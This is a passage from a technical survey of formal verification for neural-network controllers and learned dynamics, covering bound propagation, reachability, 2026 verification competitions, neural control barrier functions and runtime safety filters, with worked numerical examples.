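In a deeper network, the algorithm works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's units, then replaces each unit by its lower line if the weight is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative. It then substitutes the formula for the layer before and repeats the process until only the inputs are left. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The lines for each unit depend on the range of its input, which the algorithm finds by running the same procedure with that unit as the output.

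If the bound is inconclusive, α,β-CROWN cuts the box in half, typically along the input with the largest product of coefficient and width. It also searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, first over the whole box and later within the smaller ones. The number of unresolved boxes can double with every round of cuts, so input splitting suits problems with few inputs.

### Why the error grows from step to step

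The simplest way to cover several steps is to compute a box that contains every possible next state and use it as the starting region for the following step. Each box is a sound over-approximation of the reachable set, but the boxes can grow quickly.

Suppose a model rotates the state by 45° at every step, and the starting set is a square with corners at (±1, ±1). After one step the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. The next step rotates this whole box, including the four corner areas that no real trajectory can reach, and puts another upright box around it. After ten steps the box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has turned through 450° and coincides with that square.

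A rotation is linear, so the linear bounds on each step are exact, and all the growth comes from the boxes between steps. With a neural network, a wider box also leaves more ReLUs undecided and loosens their linear bounds, which widens the next box further. The bounds remain correct, but they soon overlap obstacles that no trajectory of the model would touch.

We can avoid the boxes by joining the steps into one long graph and carrying the linear bounds back to the starting state. For the rotation, ten linear maps combine into one, and no tightness is lost. This takes more computing time, because finding the input ranges for each copy of f requires passes back through all the earlier copies, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, describe this trade-off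 between tightness and computing time, and use the step-by-step version.

Other tools handle each step separately but pass a better shape than a box to the next one. A zonotope is the set of all points c + β₁g₁ + … + βₖgₖ, where c is the centre, the vectors gᵢ are called generators, and each βᵢ ranges from −1 to 1. The square has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating it rotates the two generators, so the set stays the same size after any number of steps. But every undecided ReLU adds a generator to cover the gap between its two lines. After enough steps the tool has to merge generators to save memory and time, and merging enlarges the set.

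A Taylor model consists of a polynomial in the starting state and an interval that contains the polynomial's error. It can represent curved sets, and in continuous time it can also cover every moment between two control actions, which Bak and Tran's once-a-second check of the aircraft could not do. But the polynomials require much more computation as the number of variables grows. A full polynomial of order three has 455 terms in 12 variables and 67,525 in 72, and each state variable needs its own polynomial.

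Splitting the starting set also helps, at the cost of more sets to compute.

Another remedy is to train the network so that bounds that take little compute are tight. Chaudhury and colleagues compute the boxes during training and add their volume to the training loss. They trained two controllers for a simple vehicle model with a position and a heading, weighting the volume by 4 for one and 0.05 for the other. The vehicle moved almost identically under both controllers, but the boxes were far tighter with the higher weight. Such training only encourages small boxes, so the finished controller still needs verification.

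They also trained a controller whose box at step 23 lay inside its box at step 22. The later box contains every state reachable from the earlier one, so once the vehicle is inside the step 22 box, it can never leave. A short calculation therefore proves a bound that holds for all later time, at least for the model. The step 22 box is about 5.5 units long, while the task's goal region is one unit by one.

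### Seventy-two state variables in a fifth of a second

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) combine Taylor models with linear bound propagation and run the calculation on a graphics processor. They limit the polynomials to linear terms and a few quadratic ones, so memory use grows only with the square of the number of state variables. They also pass the linear part of the Taylor model through the network, which preserves the relations between state variables. Earlier tools lost these relations because they converted the Taylor model to a box before each network calculation.

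To measure speed, they bounded a randomly initialised dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 units over 10 steps, for 128 starting sets. Their method was about 100 times faster than linear bound propagation across all the steps at once, but its sets were slightly looser.

To test how well the method works with more state variables, Shen and Chou applied it to six quadrotors (four-rotor drones) that a spring-like force pulls towards the centre of the group, and to a robot arm with ten joints that moves in a plane. They compared the computed sets with the spread of 100,000 sampled trajectories. Because samples can miss extreme cases, the ratios in the last column are upper bounds on how much the computed sets overestimate the true ones.

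| System | State variables | Horizon | Time (s) | Width relative to samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six quadrotors | 72 | 100 steps, 2 s | 0.20 | 1.37 on average, for positions |
| Arm, no splitting | 40 | 100 steps, 1 s | 0.05 | 1.75 and 1.96 at the hand |
| Arm, 512 pieces | 40 | 100 steps, 1 s | 0.39 | 1.53 and 1.44 at the hand |

These times are impressive, but the horizons are short and the starting sets are small (±0.1 radians per second for each joint of the arm). Splitting also achieves little in many dimensions. The arm has forty variables, and 512 pieces are only enough to halve nine of them once.

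Longer horizons were a problem mainly for neural controllers in continuous time. For one quadrotor, the median ratio of the computed set's volume to the sampled volume rose from 1.9 to 18.6 when the horizon was made five times longer. This median excludes sets that became infinite, and Shen and Chou report that 42% of trajectories were unstable. Splitting the three orientation angles into eight pieces in total reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the unstable share to 24%. For a learned discrete-time model, the ratio rose only from 1.3 to 1.9 over the same increase in horizon.

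Shen and Chou then used the sets for planning. A robot arm had to push a T-shaped block to a target while keeping it out of a forbidden area. The planner samples many action sequences, computes the reachable set for each, and adds a penalty if the set touches the forbidden area. Under large disturbances, this method succeeded more often than planning on predicted states alone. On a real arm, the planner produced about ten plans per second, though Shen and Chou describe the hardware test as qualitative. The planner can still choose a sequence that incurs the penalty, so a guarantee requires checking that the chosen plan's reachable set stays outside the forbidden area.

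### From the model to the machine

Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics. If f predicts that the block stops when the arm stops, but the real block slides another two centimetres, even a perfect bound on f is wrong about where the block ends up.

To connect the two, we need a certified model error, a number ε such that the model's next state differs from the true next state by at most ε, for every state and action in a stated region. The verifier then enlarges the set by ε after every step, and the result contains the true states as well. The errors can also amplify one another. If one step can magnify a difference between two states by a factor of L, the total error after T steps can be as large as

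ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

With ε = 1 centimetre and ten steps, the error bound is 10 centimetres for L = 1 and 113 centimetres for L = 1.5. The proof covers only the steps before the enlarged sets leave the region where ε is certified.

How we obtain ε depends on what we know about the machine. When its equations are available, a verifier can bound the difference between them and the network that approximates them, because this difference is also a computation graph. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) concerns such networks.

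Suppose the true dynamics contain the term x², with x between 0 and 1, and a network approximates it by 0.5x + ReLU(x − 0.5). The two agree exactly at 0, 0.5 and 1, so a test at those three points would show no error at all. To bound the error in between, split the range at 0.5. On the left half the ReLU is zero, and the tangent to x² at 0.25 gives

x² ≥ 0.5x − 0.0625,

so the network is never more than 0.0625 too high. The chord gives x² ≤ 0.5x, so it is never too low. The right half leads to the same numbers, which makes ε = 0.0625 a proven bound for the whole range.

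It is a bound relative to the equations, so it does not cover worn brakes that the equations leave out.

Without equations, the bound has to come from measurements and an assumption. If we know how fast the model's error can change across states, we can measure it on a fine grid and bound it between the grid points. But a grid with ten values for each of a quadrotor's 12 state variables requires 10¹² measurements. Shen and Chou suggest conformal prediction, which needs far fewer measurements but gives a bound that holds only with some probability. The planner also undermines the exchangeability that conformal prediction assumes, because it searches for actions with good predicted outcomes and so tends to pick the ones for which the model is too optimistic.

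### The 2026 competitions

Two annual competitions show what current tools can handle. VNN-COMP tests verifiers on networks in isolation. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first out of 13 tools, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds without branching, came ninth. The 30 benchmarks comprised 3,618 instances. Ladner and colleagues give the sizes of the networks, and a selection shows how widely they vary.

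| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a neural controller | 275 | 6 |
| Neural certificates for control | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generators, each joined to a second network that judges its images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

A network can be on the list even if the tools did not solve its instances. The control networks are tiny compared with the image networks, and the largest network in the table is less than one-twentieth the size of a vision-language-action policy with 3 billion parameters. This year VNN-COMP also introduced a property format that allows nonlinear conditions and properties involving several networks. One of the new benchmarks is a nonlinear version of adaptive cruise control.

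The other competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural controllers in closed loop, which is closer to the subject of this section. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 benchmarks but do not rank the tools. The plants have between 2 and 12 state variables, and the controllers are small, with three layers of 64 units for a quadrotor and two of 256 for a spacecraft. Every benchmark supplies equations for the plant, so none tests a learned dynamics model.

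The tool CORA, which uses a curved generalisation of zonotopes, proved 14 of its 23 instances, found violations in seven, and reached no verdict on two. It took 33 seconds to prove that the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, reaches its target height within five seconds. CORA failed on the spacecraft, which has only four state variables. Simulated trajectories looked stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the computed set "explodes over time". The spacecraft benchmark runs for 40 seconds and has a much larger starting set than the quadrotor's. For a pole balancing on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, leaving less than 3% of the original volume.

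In one benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify an ordinary controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify a controller of the same size trained on sets of states instead of single points.

Simplifications can also change the verification result. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the pilot can choose among several accelerations, but tools may simplify this to a single choice per step. For one initial vertical speed, CORA proved the system safe with the middle acceleration but found a near collision with the worst one. Another tool, immrax, treats the controller as acting continuously. The benchmarks specify a controller that updates at fixed intervals, so immrax's proofs apply to a slightly different system.

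### How far to trust a verifier

A verifier is a large program, and users have to take its proofs on trust. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, but a verdict of "proved" comes with no similarly easy check. The VNN-COMP organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so a false proof earns full points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

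Some "proved" verdicts are not intended as proofs. SobolBox, which came twelfth, looks for extreme outputs by sampling the network, and its developer calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". NNV and its successor n2v include a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

Rounding errors matter for borderline properties such as y − 0.5x ≥ 0, which holds with equality at x = 0. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for floating-point error when it runs on a CPU. In earlier years, VNN-COMP allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that is valid only within the tolerance still earns points but no longer counts against another tool's proof.

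Verification tools can also have ordinary bugs. A late bug made the tool Agate produce invalid counterexamples, which its developer partly blames for its last place. The concern is more pressing because the developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up, built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so Vibecheck's rank suggests that the organisers caught few errors in its answers. But they can catch an error only if another tool refutes the answer.

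Developers can test verifiers too. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the outputs lie within the bounds ACT computed. Even one output outside those bounds shows that they are wrong. VNN-COMP now includes SoundnessBench, a benchmark for testing verifiers. As with tests of the networks, passing does not rule out errors elsewhere.

Proof checking would be a stronger method, in which the verifier records its boxes and slopes and a much smaller program rechecks the result in exact arithmetic. For y − 0.5x, the record contains only the slopes 0.5 and 0, and anyone can check that the terms in x cancel. A proof by branch and bound needs such a record for every box, and the checker must also confirm that the boxes leave no gap. The full record could have tens of thousands of entries, but checking each one requires no search. VNN-COMP does not require such a record.

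## A neural control barrier function: checking a learned certificate

The barrier function for the car and the wall was easy to derive because a car's stopping distance has a simple formula. For most machines, nobody can write a formula for the margin left after the best evasive manoeuvre, so engineers have a computer search for a suitable function, traditionally only among polynomials.

### Sums of squares, and where they stop

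Take a system with one state variable that must stay between −1 and 1. It moves according to dx/dt = 0.5 − x and has no control input. The candidate B(x) = 1 − x² is zero or positive exactly on the safe set. With α = 1, the barrier condition is

−2x(0.5 − x) + 1 − x² = x² − x + 1 ≥ 0.

The polynomial x² − x + 1 equals (x − 0.5)² + 0.75. A square is never negative, so the condition holds for every x. Sum-of-squares programming automates this trick. For polynomial dynamics, it turns the search for a certificate into a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Dawson and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials, and that the method only works if the dynamics are polynomial.

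The method cannot be used if the equations of motion contain even one sine. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) includes such a system, and a search over neural networks still works for it. Even polynomial dynamics can need complicated certificates. The Darboux system, a standard test case, has two state variables and no terms above degree two, but Vertovec and colleagues cite a report that it has no certificate of this type with a degree below six.

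A neural network can represent many more shapes, and engineers can add units if the shape is still too simple. Unlike the sum-of-squares method, however, training a network does not produce a proof along with the function.

### Training on sampled states

Vertovec and colleagues sample states, sort them into safe and unsafe ones, and adjust the network to reduce a weighted sum of penalties. In simplified form, with a small margin δ:

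- a safe state costs max(0, δ − B(x)), which pushes B above zero;
- an unsafe state costs max(0, B(x) + δ), which pushes B below zero;
- a safe state also costs something if it violates the CBF condition, in proportion to the violation.

The training method replaces max with a smooth function, penalises the worst unsafe samples a second time, and adds the CBF condition only after the network has learned to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

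These penalties can conflict. A car one metre from the wall at highway speed will crash but has not hit anything yet, so the first penalty pushes B up. But if B is negative beyond the wall, it cannot satisfy the CBF condition all the way from the car's current state to the crash. B should therefore be negative at the current state, where the condition then no longer matters. As Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025) explain in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, the condition needs to hold only where the finished function is zero or positive, and that region is unknown before training. Fixing a region in advance makes the result more cautious than necessary, so they apply the condition only to selected samples.

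*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that even a total penalty of zero does not by itself produce a certificate, because it covers only the sampled states.

### Counterexamples as training data

Counterexample-guided synthesis alternates between training and verification. The learner fits a candidate to the samples, and the verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds that state to the training data and fits a new candidate. This repeats until the verifier proves that no violation exists.

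Suppose the learner is fitting a barrier function h = d − kv² for the car and starts with the optimistic k = 1/12. At 10 m/s, the CBF condition fails for distances between 8.33 and 10 metres, and the verifier returns the counterexample d = 9. A car at 10 m/s cannot stop within 9 metres, so no value of k can repair the condition there, and the learner must make h negative. With a margin of 0.5, it needs 9 − 100k ≤ −0.5, so it chooses k = 0.095, which moves the boundary at 10 m/s to 9.5 metres.

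The verifier now finds a violation at 9.75 metres, and the learner moves to k = 0.1025. Under full braking, h changes at the rate v(10k − 1), which is no longer negative at any forward speed, so the loop ends with a valid function. At 10 m/s this function requires 10.25 metres, 25 centimetres more than the car needs. The margin causes this excess, but without it the loop might never finish, because the learner could move the boundary just past each counterexample and keep approaching 10 metres without reaching it.

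The verifier in such a loop may raise false alarms. Shakhesi and colleagues' verifier takes a box of states, computes the best action at its centre, and checks whether that action satisfies the condition throughout the box. If it doesn't, the verifier splits the box. Once a box is very small, the verifier stops splitting and reports the box's centre as a counterexample, which may be a false alarm. A false alarm only adds another round of training, and they show that their method never produces a false proof.

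Their condition also allows for disturbances. If a disturbance can move the next state up to w away from its predicted value, and h changes by at most L per unit of distance, the condition must hold with a margin of Lw. A certified model error like those discussed in the previous section can replace w, and the certificate then covers the real machine as well as the model.

### The formula to be proved

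Vertovec and colleagues verify a finished network. Written out for a network B and a safe set S within a bounded region X, the formula from the first section requires that

- for every x in S, either B(x) < 0 or ∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of ∇B(x)·g(x)u + αB(x) ≥ 0;
- for every x in X outside S, B(x) < 0.

The second line only bounds the network's output, which ordinary linear bound propagation can do. The first line also contains the gradient ∇B. For a network with two hidden layers, the chain rule gives

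∇B = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁,

where the matrices W hold the weights, and the diagonal matrices D hold the slope of each unit at x. These slopes change with x, and so do the dynamics f and g that multiply the gradient. The verifier therefore has to bound a sum of products whose factors all vary together. If it bounds each factor separately, it loses the connection between them, as interval arithmetic did for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

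The maximum over u is fairly easy to handle because the expression is linear in u. If each input has a fixed lower and upper limit, the expression reaches its maximum with each input at one of its limits. The verifier can also use one action for a whole region, since any allowed action gives a valid lower bound on the maximum.

The formula can hold without certifying any state, as it does when B = −1 everywhere, so the size of the certified set matters too. Even when the formula holds, the state can leave X. In one of the test cases below, a pole balances on a cart, and X includes only angles up to 30 degrees. If B is positive at 30 degrees, the pole may tip further, into unchecked states, without violating the formula. Proving safety for all time also requires B to be negative along the outer edge of X, or dynamics that keep the state from crossing that edge.

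### Linear bounds on a gradient

Earlier tools passed the negation of the formula to a general solver such as dReal, which handles nonlinear formulas over the real numbers. The solver encloses the variables in intervals, discards parts that cannot contain a solution, and splits the rest. If nothing remains, the original formula holds. Otherwise, dReal reports a solution that may satisfy the constraints only to within a tolerance the user chooses. This works for any common function, but it becomes very slow when the formula contains every unit of a network and its slope.

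Vertovec and colleagues replace the formula with a stricter one that is linear in x on each small region. If the linear version is true, so is the original.

The method first bounds the slope of each unit. The networks use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function whose slope is 1 − tanh²(y), and the method encloses this slope between two straight lines, just as linear bound propagation encloses the function itself. ReLU is less convenient because its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so when a unit's input could be either negative or positive, the bounds on its slope are 0 and 1.

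The products need another tool, which Garth McCormick published in 1976. Take the example from the start of this section for x between 0 and 1. The gradient a = −2x lies between −2 and 0, and the speed b = 0.5 − x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic allows ab = −1 together with B = 0, so it cannot prove the barrier condition. McCormick's relaxation uses the fact that two factors with the same sign have a product that is at least zero:

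(a + 2)(b + 0.5) ≥ 0 gives ab ≥ −0.5a − 2b − 1 = 3x − 2,

(0 − a)(0.5 − b) ≥ 0 gives ab ≥ 0.5a = −x.

Both bounds on ab are linear in x, and so is any weighted average of them. Vertovec and colleagues always use equal weights, which here gives ab ≥ x − 1. On the same range, B = 1 − x² is at least 1 − x. These lower bounds on ab and B add up to zero, which proves the condition without splitting. The first of the original two bounds on ab is too low by (a + 2)(b + 0.5), so halving the ranges of both factors cuts its largest possible gap to a quarter.

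To bound a network's gradient, the algorithm starts at the last layer and works backward, replacing each product with linear bounds before multiplying by another layer. It then applies the same relaxation to the product of the gradient and the dynamics.

The dynamics f also need linear bounds. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces f with its tangent at the centre of the region, and the second derivative limits the error. For example, the tangent to e^(−x) at zero is 1 − x, and the error is at most 0.0056 for x between −0.1 and 0.1. If f is itself a neural network, linear bound propagation gives the bounds directly.

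The algorithm does all this on a simplex, a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three. A linear function on a simplex has its minimum at a corner, so with n state variables the algorithm needs to evaluate the function only at the n + 1 corners. If the bounds are inconclusive, the algorithm splits the simplex at its longest edge and tries again on both halves. Vertovec and colleagues prefer simplices to boxes because the CBF condition mixes several state variables, which makes cuts along a single variable less effective.

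### Six certificates on an old graphics card

They tested the method on six systems and gave dReal the same trained networks. Four have no control input, so their certificates are barrier certificates in the narrower sense. Three of these four systems have two state variables, and the fourth, a drone avoiding an obstacle, has three. The other two, a point that steers around a disc and the cart with a pole, have a control input.

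| System | State variables | Units per hidden layer | Time (s) | Regions examined | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control input | 2 or 3 | 64, 64 | 1.66 | 1,432 | 635 |
| No control input | 2 or 3 | 64, 64 | 5.83 | 3,554 | 1,820 |
| No control input | 2 or 3 | 64, 64 | 25.4 | 25,446 | timeout |
| No control input | 2 or 3 | 128, 256, 128 | 145 | 9,142 | timeout |
| Point and disc | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 | 4,608 | not applicable |
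| Cart and pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 2,147 | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

The method proved the formula on the whole region in all six cases. In the cases dReal finished, it took more than 300 times as long. The dReal comparison used tools built for systems without a free control input, which is why two entries are missing.

Vertovec and colleagues used a GTX 1060 graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, a consumer model that was ten years old when they presented the work at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026. A current card would reduce all the times considerably. The researchers also left the McCormick weights fixed, although optimising them could tighten the bounds.

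Each region takes about 1 millisecond to check for the networks with two layers of 64 units and 16 milliseconds for the largest network. The largest network has about 15 times as many parameters, so the time per region rose roughly in proportion to network size. This increase is mild, and parallel hardware can offset much of it. In the cart and pole test, the time came from the number of regions. Each took only 0.7 milliseconds, but there were more than 100 times as many as in any other test.

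### Exact checks for ReLU networks

Checking a ReLU network doesn't require small regions. The network is linear on each piece of the state space where no unit switches between active and inactive, so its gradient is constant there and needs no bounds. By Nagumo's theorem, the rate of change of B matters only on the boundary of the certified set, where B = 0. *SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks only the pieces that the boundary crosses.

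The algorithm first draws a line from a safe state to an unsafe one. B changes sign along the line, so the line must cross the boundary, and the search starts at the piece where it crosses. The algorithm then flips one unit at a time between active and inactive, and uses a linear program to check whether the neighbouring piece also touches the boundary. It stops when it finds no new pieces. For each piece, it tries a simple sufficient condition before an exact but slower check. If the dynamics are linear, the exact check is another linear program. Otherwise it may need dReal, though only on one piece at a time.

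The gradient jumps where pieces meet, so the ordinary CBF condition does not apply at these hinges. Zhang and colleagues checked the hinges separately, which took about a quarter of the total time on a spacecraft docking problem.

They also train the network to have fewer pieces, by penalising it when nearby boundary states activate different units. For the spacecraft, which has six state variables, this reduced the number of boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627 in a network with four layers of eight units. The certified set still covered 98.6% of the safe region.

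| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Boundary pieces | Time (s) | Earlier exact method (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 of 512 | 15 | 3.3 | 631 |
| Drone and tree | 3 | 1 of 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 | 207 |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 4 of 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 | 299 |
| Eight-variable test system | 8 | 2 of 8 | 73 | 0.54 | over 3 hours |
| Eight-variable test system | 8 | 4 of 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 | over 3 hours |

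The networks for six and eight variables are tiny, so verifying eight variables in half a second doesn't show that the method avoids the problem of the cart and pole. A network with two layers of eight units has at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of active and inactive units, however many inputs it has. With 16 units per layer, the limit is over four billion. For the spacecraft, this increase raised the number of boundary pieces from 2,753 to 204,175 under the weakest version of the penalty, and without the penalty verification timed out. The method can handle more state variables as long as a small network is flexible enough to describe a useful safe set. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-dimensional systems remain challenging, and that exact verification of networks without ReLUs is an open problem.

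### Guarantees built into training

Another approach is to make the proof part of the training. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) computes the loss on sets of states instead of individual samples. The loss contains sound bounds for all the conditions of a barrier certificate, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid, without a separate verifier. Training also encourages the network to take a shape that is easy to bound, as it did for the controllers that Chaudhury and colleagues trained on boxes. Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that their method scales well with the number of state variables. It applies to barrier certificates rather than control barrier functions, so it does not have to show that a suitable action exists at every state.

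The grid argument that bounds a model's error between measured points also works for barrier conditions. If a condition holds at a sampled state by a margin of 0.1, and its value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance (a Lipschitz constant of 1), it holds everywhere within 0.1 of that state. To cover a region that extends from −1 to 1 in every variable, a regular grid needs 225 samples for two variables, 160,000 for four and 244 million for six.

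Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, reduce the number of samples needed. They use the sampled states as the corners of simplices and make the barrier linear on each simplex, so it is equivalent to a ReLU network. An optimiser then chooses the barrier's values at the corners directly, under constraints that include a safety margin for the space between them. The margin is the product of the barrier's steepest slope, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and the diameter of the simplex. The method needs recorded transitions from one state to the next and a correct Lipschitz constant, but no equations of motion. If the constant is estimated from data and the estimate is too low, the proof is invalid. Their demonstrations use systems with two state variables.

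### Why more state variables still cost so much

The cart and pole required about three million regions for four state variables. A uniform grid with the same number of cells would have about 42 divisions per variable. The following table extends this grid to other systems, at 0.7 milliseconds per cell.

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,740 | 1.2 seconds |
| 4 | 3 million | 36 minutes |
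| 6 | 5.3 billion | 43 days |
| 8 | 9.2 trillion | 206 years |
| 12 (a quadrotor) | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 620 million years |

The first row is close to the fastest result in the experiments, which had 1,432 regions and took 1.66 seconds. The other rows are only a rough guide, because the algorithm splits finely only where B or the CBF condition is close to zero, and because every system has its own dynamics. Still, they show why faster hardware helps so little, since a graphics card 42 times as fast makes room for just one more state variable. Simplices make the problem harder, because a standard way of cutting an n-dimensional box into simplices produces n! of them, which is 24 for four variables and 479 million for twelve.

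The number of divisions needed per variable, though, depends on how loose the bounds are and how much slack the certificate has. With four divisions instead of 42, a grid for twelve variables has 17 million cells and takes a little over three hours to check. Tighter relaxations and training on sets both aim to reduce the number of divisions, so they can help more than a faster computer.

The same problem affects related certificates. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) concerns functions that prove a system will settle at a target. Its verifier also runs branch and bound on a graphics processor, and uses bounds on higher derivatives to avoid unnecessary splits. This makes verification substantially faster, but the time required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can make verification intractable. The paper suggests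 reducing the number of variables or dividing a large system into parts that can be checked separately. Both work only if the system's structure allows it, as in a group of vehicles that each react only to their neighbours.

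## Safety certificates computed while the system runs

Runtime synthesis means computing a safe action, a certificate or a safety bound during operation, from current measurements. An offline proof has to cover every state in a region, but a controller choosing its next action only has to check the CBF condition at the current state, which takes one evaluation of h, its gradient and the dynamics.

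### The closest safe action

Suppose a network that nobody has verified proposes an action u₀. The standard safety filter replaces it with the solution of a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u₀|² over the allowed inputs u,

subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

When the filter runs, x has a known value, so the condition is linear in u. If the input limits are also linear, finding the safe action closest to the proposed one is a quadratic program (QP), which standard solvers can solve quickly.

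For the car at 12 metres and 10 m/s, with α = 1, the condition is u ≤ −4. The network outputs u₀ = 0, which means coasting. The program minimises u² over all u between −5 and −4, so the answer is u = −4. If the network had output −4.5, the filter would have left it unchanged. At 20 metres and the same speed, the condition is u ≤ 0, so the filter leaves u₀ = 0 unchanged and the car coasts.

With a single input, the QP only clips its value. When there are several inputs, it changes only the part of the action that affects safety. For example, when a drone that takes velocity commands approaches a tree at an angle, the filter reduces its speed towards the tree without changing its sideways speed.

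The proof from the first section covers any controller that satisfies the CBF condition and varies smoothly enough with the state. It doesn't depend on how the network produces its proposal, so the network can have 7 billion parameters without making the filtering harder.

### What the filter relies on

The function h must be a valid CBF. With the optimistic h = d − v²/12, the condition at 9 metres and 10 m/s is u ≤ −5.6, but the brakes can only reach −5, so the program has no solution.

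The filter needs a correct estimate of the state. If the camera overestimates every distance, the filter places the wall farther away than it is, and the car could hit it. Subtracting a conformal bound on the error from each distance, as in the first section, keeps the car safe only with the probability that the bound holds.

The condition also requires a bound on the model's error. If the true rate of change of h can be up to ε lower than the model predicts, the right-hand side must be −α(h) + ε. Without this margin, worn brakes invalidate the filter's guarantee, just as they invalidated the offline proof.

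Finally, the answer has to arrive within 0.2 seconds, the time in which the coasting car uses up its margin. No solver takes that long to find one unknown, but a slow camera network feeding the filter may.

A filter that meets all these conditions can still prevent the machine from completing its task. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, point out that CBF filters can produce unbounded trajectories and spurious equilibria, states in which the machine gets stuck. For example, a robot whose goal is behind a wide wall may drive up to the wall and stay there, because the filter removes the forward motion and the controller outputs no other motion. They therefore compute reachable sets during operation to determine where the filtered system could go. Solving the filter's optimisation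 problem repeatedly would take too long, so they train a network to imitate its solutions, bound the network's outputs with a verifier, and enlarge the resulting sets by a bound on how far the system using the network can deviate from the one using the filter.

### When the program has no solution

The condition can be infeasible because h is invalid, or because a disturbance has pushed the state outside C, where the condition may require more than the machine can do. Two valid barrier functions can also conflict. If avoiding the wall requires u ≤ −4 and avoiding a truck close behind requires u ≥ −3, no u satisfies both conditions, even though each can be satisfied alone.

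Engineers often add a slack variable, which permits violations of the condition and penalizes them heavily. The program then always has a solution, but the solution may be unsafe.

A backup controller keeps the guarantee by using a fixed rule u_b and a backup set, a region inside the safe set that the machine never leaves while it follows u_b. During operation, the filter simulates u_b from the current state for T seconds and certifies the state if the simulated path stays safe and ends in the backup set. From a certified state, the machine always has at least one safe action, because following u_b takes it along the safe path into the backup set, where it stays. This method doesn't require a formula for h over the whole state space.

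How much this certifies depends on the manoeuvre. Full braking gives the car the familiar h = d − v²/10. A backup controller that brakes at only 2 m/s², for passenger comfort, needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so the filter cannot certify the car at 12 metres even though full braking would stop it in 10. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (Safari and Hoagg, 2026) reviews attempts to reduce this caution by delaying the switch to the backup controller or combining several backup controllers. These methods still depend on manoeuvres fixed in advance, and they use the simulation only for safety, leaving the task to a separate planner.

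### Predicted-flow control barrier functions

Safari and Hoagg replace the fixed manoeuvre with a plan that can change at every moment. The plan is a short list of numbers θ, such as the acceleration at four points in time with straight lines between them. Simulating the plan from the current state gives a path, the predicted flow, and two margins:

- the smallest value of the safety function h_s anywhere on the path, where h_s ≥ 0 defines the safe set;
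- the value of the backup set's barrier function at the end of the path.

If both are at least zero, the whole path is safe and ends in the backup set. For the car at 12 metres, a plan could brake at the full 5 m/s² for 1.5 seconds. The car would then be 2.6 metres from the wall and moving at 2.5 m/s. Gentle braking from that speed needs only 1.6 metres, so the starting state now has a certificate, which the gentle backup controller alone could not provide.

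The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Measure the state and simulate the plan.
2. Compute how both margins change with the state and the plan.
3. Solve a QP for the action and the rate at which to change the plan. Neither margin may fall faster than its own speed limit, as in the CBF condition. Within these constraints, the QP favours changes that lower the cost of the whole path, such as its distance from the goal.
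4. Apply the action and update the plan.

Input limits could still leave this QP without a solution. Safari and Hoagg prevent that by adding a variable, the planning-time shift γ, which tracks how much of the plan has elapsed. The simulation covers only the part from γ to T, and the QP also determines how fast γ grows.

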